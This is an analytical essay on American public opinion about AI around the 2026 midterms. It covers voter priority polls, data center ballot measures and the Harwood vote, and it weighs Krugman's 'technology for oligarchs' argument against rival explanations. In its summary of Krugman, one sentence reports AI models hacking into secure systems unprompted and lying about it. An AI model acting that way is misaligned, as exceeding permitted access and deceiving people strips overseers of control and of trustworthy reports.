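| Fieldwork | Publication | Population and sample size | AI is the biggest issue | AI is in the top two | Cost of living is in the top two |
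|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 17–20, 2026 | 2026 | 1,012 voters in the likely electorate | 1% | 3% | 46% |
| July 9–13, 2026 | 2026 | 1,004 voters in the likely electorate | 2% | 4% | 45% |

The rise from 1% to 2% could easily be chance. AI ranked low in both polls, but it wasn't last in either. In July, 4% of voters put it in their top two, compared with 2% for abortion, 2% for gun rights and 6% for the environment and climate change. Most people would agree that abortion affects American elections, so a low rank on this kind of question doesn't prove that an issue has no political effect, though it does show that few voters put the issue ahead of everyday costs such as groceries.

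The July poll predates Amodei's essay and the rest of the September debate, which could have made AI a higher priority, but there is little sign in the autumn polls that it did. An AP-NORC survey found that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In a Pew Research Center report published on October 8, the economy was again the top issue for voters of both parties, and clear majorities of both called the future of democracy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

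The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states for the election, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). About 4 in 10 said the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy (PBS News). All other issues combined, including immigration, health care and AI, accounted for only about 3 in 10 voters.

The most direct figure comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm that asked people after the election what had driven their votes. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). This result and Echelon's don't form a trend, because Cygnal asked about the respondent's own vote and Echelon asked about the country. But if the September warnings had made AI a leading issue for many voters, Cygnal would probably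 have found more than 1%.

### Why did exit polls find that data centers mattered?

Exit polls seemed to show the opposite. Data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took a similar result as evidence that data centers had been a top issue.

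The results differ mostly because pollsters asked different questions. A voter asked about one issue at a time can call the cost of living, corruption, immigration and data centers all major factors, but can name only one of them when asked for a single choice. More than half of voters can therefore call data centers a major factor even if almost nobody decided their vote on that basis.

The cost of living shows how much a poll's format matters. It was the top issue in Echelon's polls, but in the Associated Press poll, roughly half of voters called it crucial to their choice for Congress and about as many said the same of government corruption (EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026)). If "major factor" and "crucial" meant the same thing, data centers would have mattered as much as prices, but they probably don't, since it is easier to call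 something a major factor. CBS News itself noted that data centers were not the most crucial issue.

The polls also asked about different things. Cygnal's 1% figure was for AI, while CBS asked about data centers, which can bother people who have never thought about AI policy.

When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, Mills reported. Many voters evidently want the government to be tougher on AI companies but choose candidates for other reasons.

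### The data center ballot measures

Some voters could vote directly on data centers on November 3. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states, and its *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) gives Fortune's count of 45. The counts probably differ because some measures also covered other large projects, and each outlet had to choose which to include.

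Voters took the side of limiting data centers in 40 of 41 contests, as Bonatesta (2026) reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*. The measures varied a lot:

| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Ban some data centers, such as large ones | 12 | Approved |
| Stop data center development for six months | 3 | Approved |
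| Introduce zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Require voters' approval for large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Require financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Approved |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Rejected |
| Allow data centers on particular land | 5 | Rejected |
| Uphold terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
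| Require extra review of large developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Rejected |

Voters approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 in favor of them. Neither a habit of approving whatever is on the ballot nor a habit of voting no when unsure would produce both results. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker of the measures, sorted every result into "restrict" or "allow" so that readers could check for such habits.

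In all, 77% of voters rejected data center development (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Of the 41 measures, 9 had no legal force and several others only set conditions for building, so Mahoney overstated the results in writing that voters outside Harwood either banned data centers or halted all planned ones.

Voters approved 17 full or partial bans and 3 temporary stops. Each measure was a yes-or-no vote, so someone who would have preferred a pause could still vote for a ban if the alternative was no limit. The larger number of bans therefore may not mean that the preference for bans was stronger than in national polls on AI, where a slowdown was more popular than a stop.

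All six local measures that Ballotpedia lists for 2026 before November 3 also ended in favor of limits. Ballotpedia is an online encyclopedia of American elections that also published Bonatesta's count. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% voted to require voter approval for certain large tax-funded development districts (Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). In Monterey Park, California, 86% of the early count in June favored a permanent ban on data centers, according to Baustin's *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (2026).

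### Did Harwood vote for data centers?

The industry's only win was in Harwood, a town of about 940 people near Fargo. Voters there rejected a proposal for stricter checks on large developments by 325 votes to 105 (76% to 24%). The proposal would have required an independent review of technical information, at least one public hearing, and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence before the city could approve a project (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

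Despite Greenwood's title, the vote wasn't clearly in favor of data centers. The proposal also covered other kinds of business, and it would not have affected the large data center that Applied Digital was already developing in Harwood. The mayor, Blake Hankey, opposed the proposal as too expensive for a small city and objected to calling the result a referendum on data centers. Residents who supported the proposal blamed a campaign against it for the result, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

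A Harwood voter who disliked data centers could still have voted no because the proposal would burden other businesses or came too late to stop the project next door. The vote is therefore weak evidence that some communities welcome data centers.

### What can a vote on a building show about AI?

A vote has some advantages over a poll. It has consequences for the people who cast it, and they usually have weeks to hear arguments from both sides. Voters also aren't just being polite to an interviewer or trying to finish a paid survey.

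The towns were far from a random sample of the country, though. Of the 41 measures on Bonatesta's list, 21 were in Ohio, 7 in Illinois, 4 in Maine and 3 in Kansas, with one each in six other states. Mahoney reported that more than half began as citizens' initiatives, so residents there had organized against data centers before the vote, while places where nobody objected to a data center had no reason to hold a vote.

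Other evidence suggests that towns without a measure might have voted similarly. CBS News found that large majorities of voters, both nationally and in every state with a close Senate race, opposed a data center in their community. EconoTimes reported that a separate poll before the election found 72% opposed.

Opposing a data center is different from opposing AI. Neighbors live with the noise, water use and higher electricity bills, while people everywhere can use the AI that runs inside. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may still want the data center built somewhere else, and someone who fears superintelligence might vote for it because it would help pay for local schools.

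Navigator's October survey allows a rough estimate of how many people like AI but oppose data centers. It found that 46% of Americans had a favorable view of AI. If voters in the towns with ballot measures had the same views, at least 23% of them (77 + 46 − 100) liked AI and still voted against data centers, or half of those who liked AI. The share could be lower if voters there were unusually hostile to AI, but the large majorities against data centers probably included many people who use and like AI.

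The votes could still slow AI. Training and running advanced models takes large amounts of computing power, so a shortage of sites would make development slower or more expensive. Forty local contests don't create that shortage by themselves, because companies can build elsewhere. None of the measures let voters say whether slower or more expensive development would be good.

### Did AI steer the midterms?

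Mousicos suggested in a headline four days before the election that superintelligent AI could affect how Americans voted. Democrats then won control of Congress, which several news outlets attributed partly to anger about AI data centers. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers had helped shape key races.

Three elections for governor are the most likely examples of such an effect. In Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have many data centers, Democrats who had taken a hard line against the centers ended long periods of Republican control (PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026)). Texas and Georgia had no local data center measures on the ballot, so choosing a candidate was the main way to vote on the issue.

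Democrats did well almost everywhere, however. By November 5, they had gained seats in 54 state legislative chambers in 33 states, for a net gain of 262 seats, Bonatesta reported. In the Associated Press poll, about 4 in 10 voters said they had used their vote for Congress to oppose Trump. A national swing like this could have produced the three victories even if data centers had no effect. Separating the two effects would require comparing Democratic gains in counties with disputed data centers to those in otherwise similar counties without them.

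CBS News found that most opponents of local data centers voted for Democrats. Democrats were already more likely to oppose the centers, so this doesn't show that the issue won the party those votes. Most Republicans also opposed having a data center nearby, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so for them the issue usually didn't outweigh party loyalty.

A Hart Research poll for the advocacy group Climate Power found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). AP-NORC had found a gap of only 2 points on AI in general. Climate Power has an interest in persuading Democrats to campaign against data centers, so its figure should be treated with some caution. Still, the large difference between the two results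 suggests that Democrats had more to gain from talking about data centers than about AI in general.

Mills quoted Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, as saying that voters felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, but weren't angry about one specific thing that AI was doing. This feeling could have helped Democrats, as the party out of power, even if voters never listed AI as a voting issue.

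Chow reported that super PACs favoring faster AI development were well funded but struggled to turn their spending into victories. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Alex Bores, one of the AI industry's top targets, had lost his race. But neither his defeat nor the losses in November prove what effect the spending had.

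Counting wins and losses can be misleading. A committee that supports 20 candidates in safe seats and 5 in close races could lose all 5 close races and still claim an 80% win rate. Another that enters only difficult races could change several results and have a lower win rate.

If Cygnal's figure is right, a rough calculation suggests that AI could have changed few results. Suppose 1% of voters chose a candidate mainly because of AI, and that they split 80% to 20% for Democrats instead of evenly. This would add 0.6 points to the Democratic margin, enough to decide only the closest races. The effect could be several times larger if AI was a second or third reason for many other voters, which a question about the main reason doesn't measure.

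The claim that AI could steer the midterms was therefore true of local decisions on data centers, where voters stopped or restricted projects, and may have been true of a few close races. The exit polls and post-election surveys contain no evidence that superintelligence, the subject of Mousicos's headline, decided who would control Congress.

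## Why Americans dislike AI: Krugman's argument and rival explanations

Few people based their vote on AI, yet most Americans wanted it slowed or more strictly regulated, and commentators disagree about why. Paul Krugman gave a mainly economic explanation in his September 30, 2026 post, *One More Reason Americans Hate AI: It Does Nothing for Them*. He offered this reason in addition to fear of the technology, which he put first.

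Krugman thought the fear of AI was obvious and justified. The AI industry warns almost daily that its products could destroy humanity or eliminate everyone's job, and AI models have hacked into secure systems without being told to and lied about it. He also suspected some companies of exaggerating the danger to make their technology seem powerful enough to be a good investment.

### Krugman's argument

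His additional reason is that AI is a technology "of, by and for oligarchs" that brings ordinary Americans hardly any benefits. The argument has six steps:

1. Companies are starting the largest investment boom in US history, bigger even than the railroad boom after the Civil War.
2. Their spending plays a major role in raising interest rates.
3. Finished data centers employ very few people. Employment in the statistical category that includes them has fallen since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.
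4. Construction isn't creating many jobs either. Nonresidential construction spending rose quickly under President Biden but has been roughly flat under Trump.
5. Construction can stay flat during a huge boom because about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing hardware and related systems, most of which comes from abroad.
6. The boom therefore makes a small number of people rich, and the usual defense of policies that favor the rich, that they create jobs, fails.

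The second step matters because it means AI can leave people worse off even if they have nothing to do with it. When companies borrow more, they compete with home buyers for the same savings, which tends to raise mortgage rates. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings conference paper and Krugman's main source, supports the part about borrowing. Capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet grew from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would be more than the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. They would need outside money for the rest. These figures don't show how much of the rise in interest rates is due to AI.

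### Is the investment boom a record?

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, estimated that AI investment in the US will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63% of GDP per year. He expects companies to complete data centers with 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032. At $41 billion per gigawatt, these would cost about $7.5 trillion. Most of the remaining $2.8 trillion is presumably for projects that companies will finish after 2032.

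His estimates changed considerably during 2026. The table compares Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft with the figures he gave in a later Brookings podcast, as reported by 许, in *史上最大投资潮*:

| Investment boom | Share of GDP per year, March draft | Share of GDP per year, podcast |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025–2032 | 2.8% | 3.63% |
| Railroads | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% | About 1.1% |
| Internet and telecommunications | 0.8% | About 1.1% |
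| Electrification | 1.1% | About 0.5% |

The exact ratios are uncertain, because even the figures for booms that ended decades ago changed between the two versions, in one case by half. But AI ranks first in both, and Van Nieuwerburgh said very strong economic growth would lower its share only to about 3%.

The bigger uncertainty is that most of this spending hasn't happened yet. By the later figures, companies would have to complete about 61% of the planned spending (2.2 / 3.63) to match the railroads. If a crash stopped half of the planned projects, AI investment would not break the record Krugman cites, but the investment already made is large.

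### What does $10 billion buy?

Krugman's key number is the share of an AI campus's cost that goes into construction. Van Nieuwerburgh's example is a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models, which costs about $8.2 billion:

| Component | Cost of the campus | Share | Out of every $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center facility | $2.2 billion | 27% | $2.7 billion |
| Power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | 5% | $0.5 billion |
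| Computing hardware and related systems | $5.6 billion | 68% | $6.8 billion |

About $3.2 billion of every $10 billion spent goes to the facility and the power infrastructure. Construction workers receive only part of this as wages, because it also pays for steel, cooling systems and transformers.

Krugman reported the share correctly, but other estimates are higher. *Financing the Data Center Boom*, by Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that advises on such deals, puts physical and electrical infrastructure at 30% to 50% of the total. Its range for the building alone, $8 million to $14 million per megawatt, includes the $11 million in Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. The two sources differ mostly on the cost of the hardware. If the true share is 50%, $10 billion of spending includes $5 billion of construction and power equipment, more than 1.5 times what Krugman's figure implies.

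The AI boom amounts to a record 3.63% of GDP, so the third that goes to construction is about 1.2% of GDP, roughly what Van Nieuwerburgh's later figures give for the whole interstate highway program. The one-third share explains why AI creates fewer construction jobs per dollar than highways did, but not why it would create few jobs in total.

### How many jobs has the boom created?

By December 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated that construction work tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 0.2% of the roughly 160 million US jobs, but about 4% of the roughly 8 million in construction. "Hardly any jobs" is a fair description for the country as a whole, especially next to more than $800 billion of capital spending by five companies in one year, but it is plainly wrong for electricians near a large site.

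Goldman's estimate and Krugman's flat construction spending can both be correct. If spending on data centers rose by $30 billion and the total didn't change, other nonresidential construction must have fallen by $30 billion. Krugman credits much of the growth under Biden to the promotion of clean energy. A decline in clean energy projects could hide a boom in data centers, and some of the 319,000 workers may have moved from those projects to data centers.

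The employment figures in his third step have a similar weakness. The category includes several activities besides data centers, so data center jobs could have increased while the total fell. Still, few people doubt that a finished data center needs little staff. In *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) concluded that the usual deals bring communities short-term construction jobs and revenue but little lasting economic gain. They also found early signs that communities can negotiate better terms.

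Goldman also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Based on these numbers, AI may have created more jobs than it destroyed. But the layoff count excludes people companies would have hired if not for AI, and companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

### Does AI do nothing for most Americans?

In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 53% of registered voters said AI had not made much difference to them personally, 26% said it had helped them and 20% said it had harmed them. Krugman's title therefore describes how a small majority of voters saw AI's effect on their own lives. The 6-point gap between "helped" and "harmed" is only slightly larger than chance could produce.

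People can benefit from AI without telling a pollster that it has helped them. Someone who uses a free chatbot and would have to be paid $20 a month to give it up gets $240 of value a year that doesn't appear in their wages or in GDP. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found in an August 2026 survey that 68% of adults used AI for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024. Most of them presumably benefit from it. Use at work is weaker evidence of benefit, because 31% of employed adults said their job requires it.

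Krugman wrote in June that AI may be the most rapidly adopted major technology in history, though its economic effects were still unclear (Krugman (2026), in *Technology and Social Change*). People probably wouldn't adopt a technology so quickly if it did nothing for them, but the benefits may feel small. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 63% of Americans had used AI. If the voters Fox surveyed were similar, at least 37% of them had used it without feeling that it had helped them.

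Americans may also benefit indirectly, through economic growth. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that the US would "basically be in a recession" without data centers, and his March draft attributed essentially all growth in late 2025 to AI investment. This complicates Krugman's argument, which relies on the same economist. But imports weaken the growth claim, because GDP counts only what a country produces and statisticians therefore subtract imported hardware. If three-quarters of the hardware came from abroad, $10 billion of investment would directly add about $4.9 billion to GDP.

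Even if AI did prevent a recession, voters might not give it credit, because people don't notice the jobs they would otherwise have lost. In the February Economist/YouGov poll, 45% of adults said AI would have a negative effect on the US economy, and 17% said the effect would be positive (Draeger 2026, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*).

The age differences are harder to reconcile with Krugman's explanation. In Fox's poll, 45% of voters under 30 said AI had helped them and 28% said it had harmed them. Fathers (46%) and men under 45 (43%) were also especially likely to say it had helped. Young adults are more likely than older people to expect AI's gains to benefit everyone. If people disliked AI because it did nothing for them, young adults should have been the last to turn against it, but Gallup and Pew both found that they turned against it more than any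 other age group.

### What reasons do people give?

Between March 23 and April 3, 2026, the polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults explaining their views on AI aloud instead of choosing answers from a list. It then transcribed and sorted their answers. The most common worries in its report, *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), were a lack of regulation, job loss and the erosion of truth through misinformation and fake videos. The largest group, 33%, was concerned but had mixed feelings.

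Some respondents did give Krugman's reason. A 39-year-old musician in California complained that AI was taking people's jobs and "funneling the money upward". A 75-year-old woman in New Jersey expected companies to take shortcuts on safety because "profit is their bottom line". But the main findings don't include interest rates or a shortage of construction jobs, and the summary doesn't give the number of people who mentioned profits or inequality.

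Slingshot also asked directly about jobs, so some of the answers on that subject were prompted. Answers about jobs were among the most personal in the survey, with people talking about their own work and households. One woman from New Jersey said AI was taking over paid work "right this minute".

People can be unhappy about being worse off without knowing why, so the silence on interest rates doesn't prove that rates are irrelevant. But high mortgage rates can make people dislike AI in particular only if they connect the two, and there is little sign that many do. People do seem to have noticed the spending on AI. In YouGov's February poll, a majority thought companies were investing too much in it.

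A CBS News poll of adults from May 13 to 15, 2026, published two days later, gives Krugman's view more support. CBS News asked what AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use to do:

| Aim | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Putting AI in the place of workers | 78% | 22% |
| Gaining power for the companies | 78% | 22% |
| Progress in science and medicine | 71% | 29% |
| Simplifying people's tasks | 68% | 32% |

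At least 56% must have believed that companies wanted both to replace workers and to gain power, which is close to Krugman's picture of a technology for oligarchs. However, at least 49% believed that companies wanted both to replace workers and to advance science and medicine. Many Americans seem to expect AI to benefit people but fear it will take their jobs. CBS News found the same combination of hope about science and worry about jobs in its September poll. It also found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, a fear that doesn't depend on who gets the profits.

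### What would each explanation predict?

Several explanations could be true at once. They differ in which people should be most hostile and in when the hostility should have grown:

| Explanation | Who should be most hostile | When hostility should have grown |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nothing for ordinary people | People who gain the least from it | After late 2024, when investment took off |
| Warnings of catastrophe | People who hear and believe the warnings | In 2023 and again in summer and fall 2026 |
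| Fear of job loss | Workers, especially those starting their careers | As AI began to threaten more jobs |
| Data centers and power bills | People near data centers | In 2025 and 2026 |
| Distrust of AI companies | People who already distrusted technology companies | Gradually, starting before ChatGPT |
| Association with Trump | Democrats | After January 2025 |
| Poor marketing | People put off by AI's name or image | No particular time, but it should fall after a rebranding |

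Krugman's explanation fits the timing of the recent decline in AI's reputation. By his account, investment in information technology took off in late 2024, and most of the decline happened between mid-2025 and early 2026. But the investment boom can't explain why concern in Pew's surveys had already jumped from 38% to 52% between December 2022 and August 2023.

### Warnings of catastrophe

That earlier jump fits the warnings better. It followed the release of ChatGPT, in the same months that prominent researchers and executives began warning publicly that AI could cause human extinction. But people were also trying chatbots for the first time, so the polls can't show which mattered more.

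The warnings of 2026 seem to have had less effect on general attitudes. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of adults in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, the share was 53%. Warnings may explain why people fear superintelligence, but not why they dislike the AI they already use. A few respondents to Slingshot's survey said, unprompted, that even the people building AI don't seem to be in control of it.

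Much of the hostility seems to be about the future. Only 20% of voters in Fox's January poll said AI had already harmed them, compared with the 55% who expected more harm than good. If the two samples held similar views, at least 35% of Americans expected more harm than good from AI even though it had not harmed them yet. Any explanation based only on people's experience so far, including Krugman's, would leave much of this hostility unexplained.

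Warnings about AI don't easily explain why Americans fear it more than people in some other countries do, since people there can read the same warnings. The economics writer Noah Smith, in an essay that Asia Times (2025) republished, cited polls showing much less fear of AI in South Korea, India, Israel and even Europe. He suggested that Americans' fear might come from political unrest, social division or a loss of contact with physical industry. The comparison shows that something besides the technology matters, but it doesn't show which of these factors is responsible.

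### Fear of losing jobs

Job fears match the recent change among young adults better than any other explanation. Pew Research Center asked in 2024 and again in June 2026 whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in the US. The last column gives the change over the same period in the share who were more concerned than excited about AI:

| Age | Fewer jobs, 2024 | Fewer jobs, 2026 | Change | Change in concern about AI |
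|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 | −9 |

The four groups rank in the same order in both columns of changes. If the two changes were unrelated, this would happen one time in 24. With so few groups, this is suggestive rather than conclusive, and something else, such as bad news about AI that mostly reached young people, could have caused both changes.

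Job fears don't explain who was most worried about AI in 2026. People aged 65 and over were the most concerned about AI but the least likely to expect it to reduce the number of jobs, probably because most of them have retired.

Gallup's results fit the pattern less well. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to increase jobs fell from 14% to 5% in a year, but pessimism about jobs also rose by 9 points, to 84%, among people aged 45 to 59. That age group overlaps with the one in which Pew found the smallest increase.

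Fear for jobs may also feed distrust of companies. Mousicos reported that businesses have a "trust deficit" on AI, possibly because people associate it with layoffs. This overlaps with Krugman's argument but is a different complaint. Workers can be angry that AI creates no new jobs without fearing for their own, and 319,000 construction openings won't reassure those who do fear losing theirs.

### Data centers and power bills

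Krugman wrote that the hostility began as opposition to local data centers and then spread to AI as a whole. The polls suggest the opposite order. More than half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, before data centers were a national issue. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *You hate data centers* (June 2026) noted that many Americans had never heard of a data center a year or so earlier. Elliott's *The GOP'S Data Center Panic* (August 2026) recalled that state leaders of all kinds had been competing to attract data centers less than a year before.

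Opposition then grew quickly. In a Gallup survey from May 2026, 71% of Americans opposed new AI data centers in their communities, and 48% were strongly opposed, according to The New Republic. Opposition to nuclear power plants in Gallup's long-running survey never exceeded 63%.

Kuo (2026), in *Data Centers Are Becoming A Big Problem For Big Tech—And Trump*, listed the practical complaints about data centers as noise, pollution, strained water supplies and higher utility rates. His example was a planned OpenAI campus in rural Ohio with 9.2 gigawatts of new gas-fired power. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus uses as much electricity as 170,000 households. At that rate, 9.2 gigawatts running continuously could supply almost 8 million households. Households may pay more if demand grows faster than supply or if utilities spread the cost of new power lines over all their customers.

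But the Annenberg surveys found that opposition to local data centers rose by almost 12 points in four months while views of AI's effect on the country barely changed. If anger about data centers were a main cause of hostility to AI, those views should have become more negative too.

Battelle (2026), in *The Data Center Debate Rages. Will It Change the Course of History?*, argued that data centers give people a physical target for older complaints about technology companies, politicians and financiers. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, considered the local objections legitimate but worried that they distract from the growing power of AI companies. If these writers are right, cheaper electricity and quieter buildings would remove only part of the opposition.

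Christopher Caldwell's New York Times essay of September 29, 2026, is about the political effects of data centers' unpopularity, so it bears more on the election than on why people dislike AI. Krugman cited it when he predicted that AI's unpopularity would matter at a time when Republicans already had many other problems. Heffernan (2026) went further in *Trump?*, ranking data centers above Trump, fuel prices, immigration enforcement and corruption as a source of voters' anger. The polls on voting priorities don't support that ranking.

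### Distrust of AI companies

Heffernan also wrote that AI's leaders had spectacularly failed to persuade the country. Others, including Waldman (2026) in *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash*, blame those leaders' past behavior. A Brookings commentary traced the distrust to social media, where a few companies collected personal data, amplified misinformation and made their own rules. Many of the same companies now lead in AI.

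Gallup's surveys offer some support. Trust in businesses' use of AI rose from 2023 to 2025, when hostility to AI fell, and dropped in 2026, when hostility returned. But trust was still 6 points higher in 2026 than in 2023, while hostility was almost back to its 2023 level, so something else must have added to the hostility. Social media companies were also already unpopular in 2021, when only 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI.

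Krugman's complaint about oligarchs belongs partly to this explanation and wasn't new. Flanders (2026) had already discussed the fight against "AI oligarchs" in *The Data Center Revolt* in March. In *AI data centers*, the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro (2026) described the same anger as a populist urge to punish success that would help America's enemies win the technology race. His account doesn't fit the party results very well. In the Chicago Council's survey, MAGA Republicans, the populist wing of their party, were less likely than other Republicans to want more regulation.

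### Does Trump make AI unpopular?

Krugman suggested that Trump's support for AI probably makes it less popular, given how unpopular Trump is. The Rutgers survey makes it possible to test this. Researchers questioned 5,154 adults from July 5 to August 1, 2026, and compared their answers with those from late 2024, before Trump returned to office:

| Confident that AI will act in the public interest | Late 2024 | July–August 2026 |
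|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 44% |
| Republicans | 45% | 56% |
| All adults | 46% | 46% |

Democrats lost about as much confidence as Republicans gained, so overall confidence stayed the same. Trump may well have influenced who distrusts AI, but there is no sign that he increased the number of people who do. Both surveys used opt-in samples, though this matters less for measuring changes in opinion than for measuring its level.

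The total also doesn't show stronger feelings. The share of adults who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%, and half said they were worried, as did 48% of people who use AI every day. Democrats may have become angry while Republicans only became more comfortable, but Rutgers' summary doesn't break down anger by party.

Slingshot's interviews show how an unpopular person can affect a product's image. People's opinions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, depended less on the chatbot than on what they already thought of Musk. Trump is much less closely associated with AI in general, and most people who use AI can do so without thinking about him.

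### Is it a marketing problem?

According to Krugman, Trump attributes AI's unpopularity to a marketing problem and thinks the name "super intelligence" will fix it. Trump argued that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound like a hoax. Lawler replied that most Americans already believe AI is real and worry about it for that reason. A name that makes AI sound more powerful could make those worries worse.

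The technology industry has adopted the new name halfheartedly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used it often and called data centers "super intelligence factories". But some AI companies told Lawler they planned to use it mainly with the president and the federal government, and others doubted it would catch on elsewhere.

AI's net favorability rose in Navigator's early-October survey, just after the announcement, but this is weak evidence for Trump's view. Most Americans had heard little or nothing about the new name by then, and the rise could be partly or entirely chance.

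A wording experiment could settle whether the name matters. If Trump is right, respondents asked about "super intelligence" should be clearly more favorable than those asked about "artificial intelligence". The experiment would be less useful for testing whether better marketing in general would help, since companies could also change what they promise or stop warning that their products might kill everyone. Stopping the warnings might improve AI's image, but it would also leave the public less informed about risks that many people building AI consider real.
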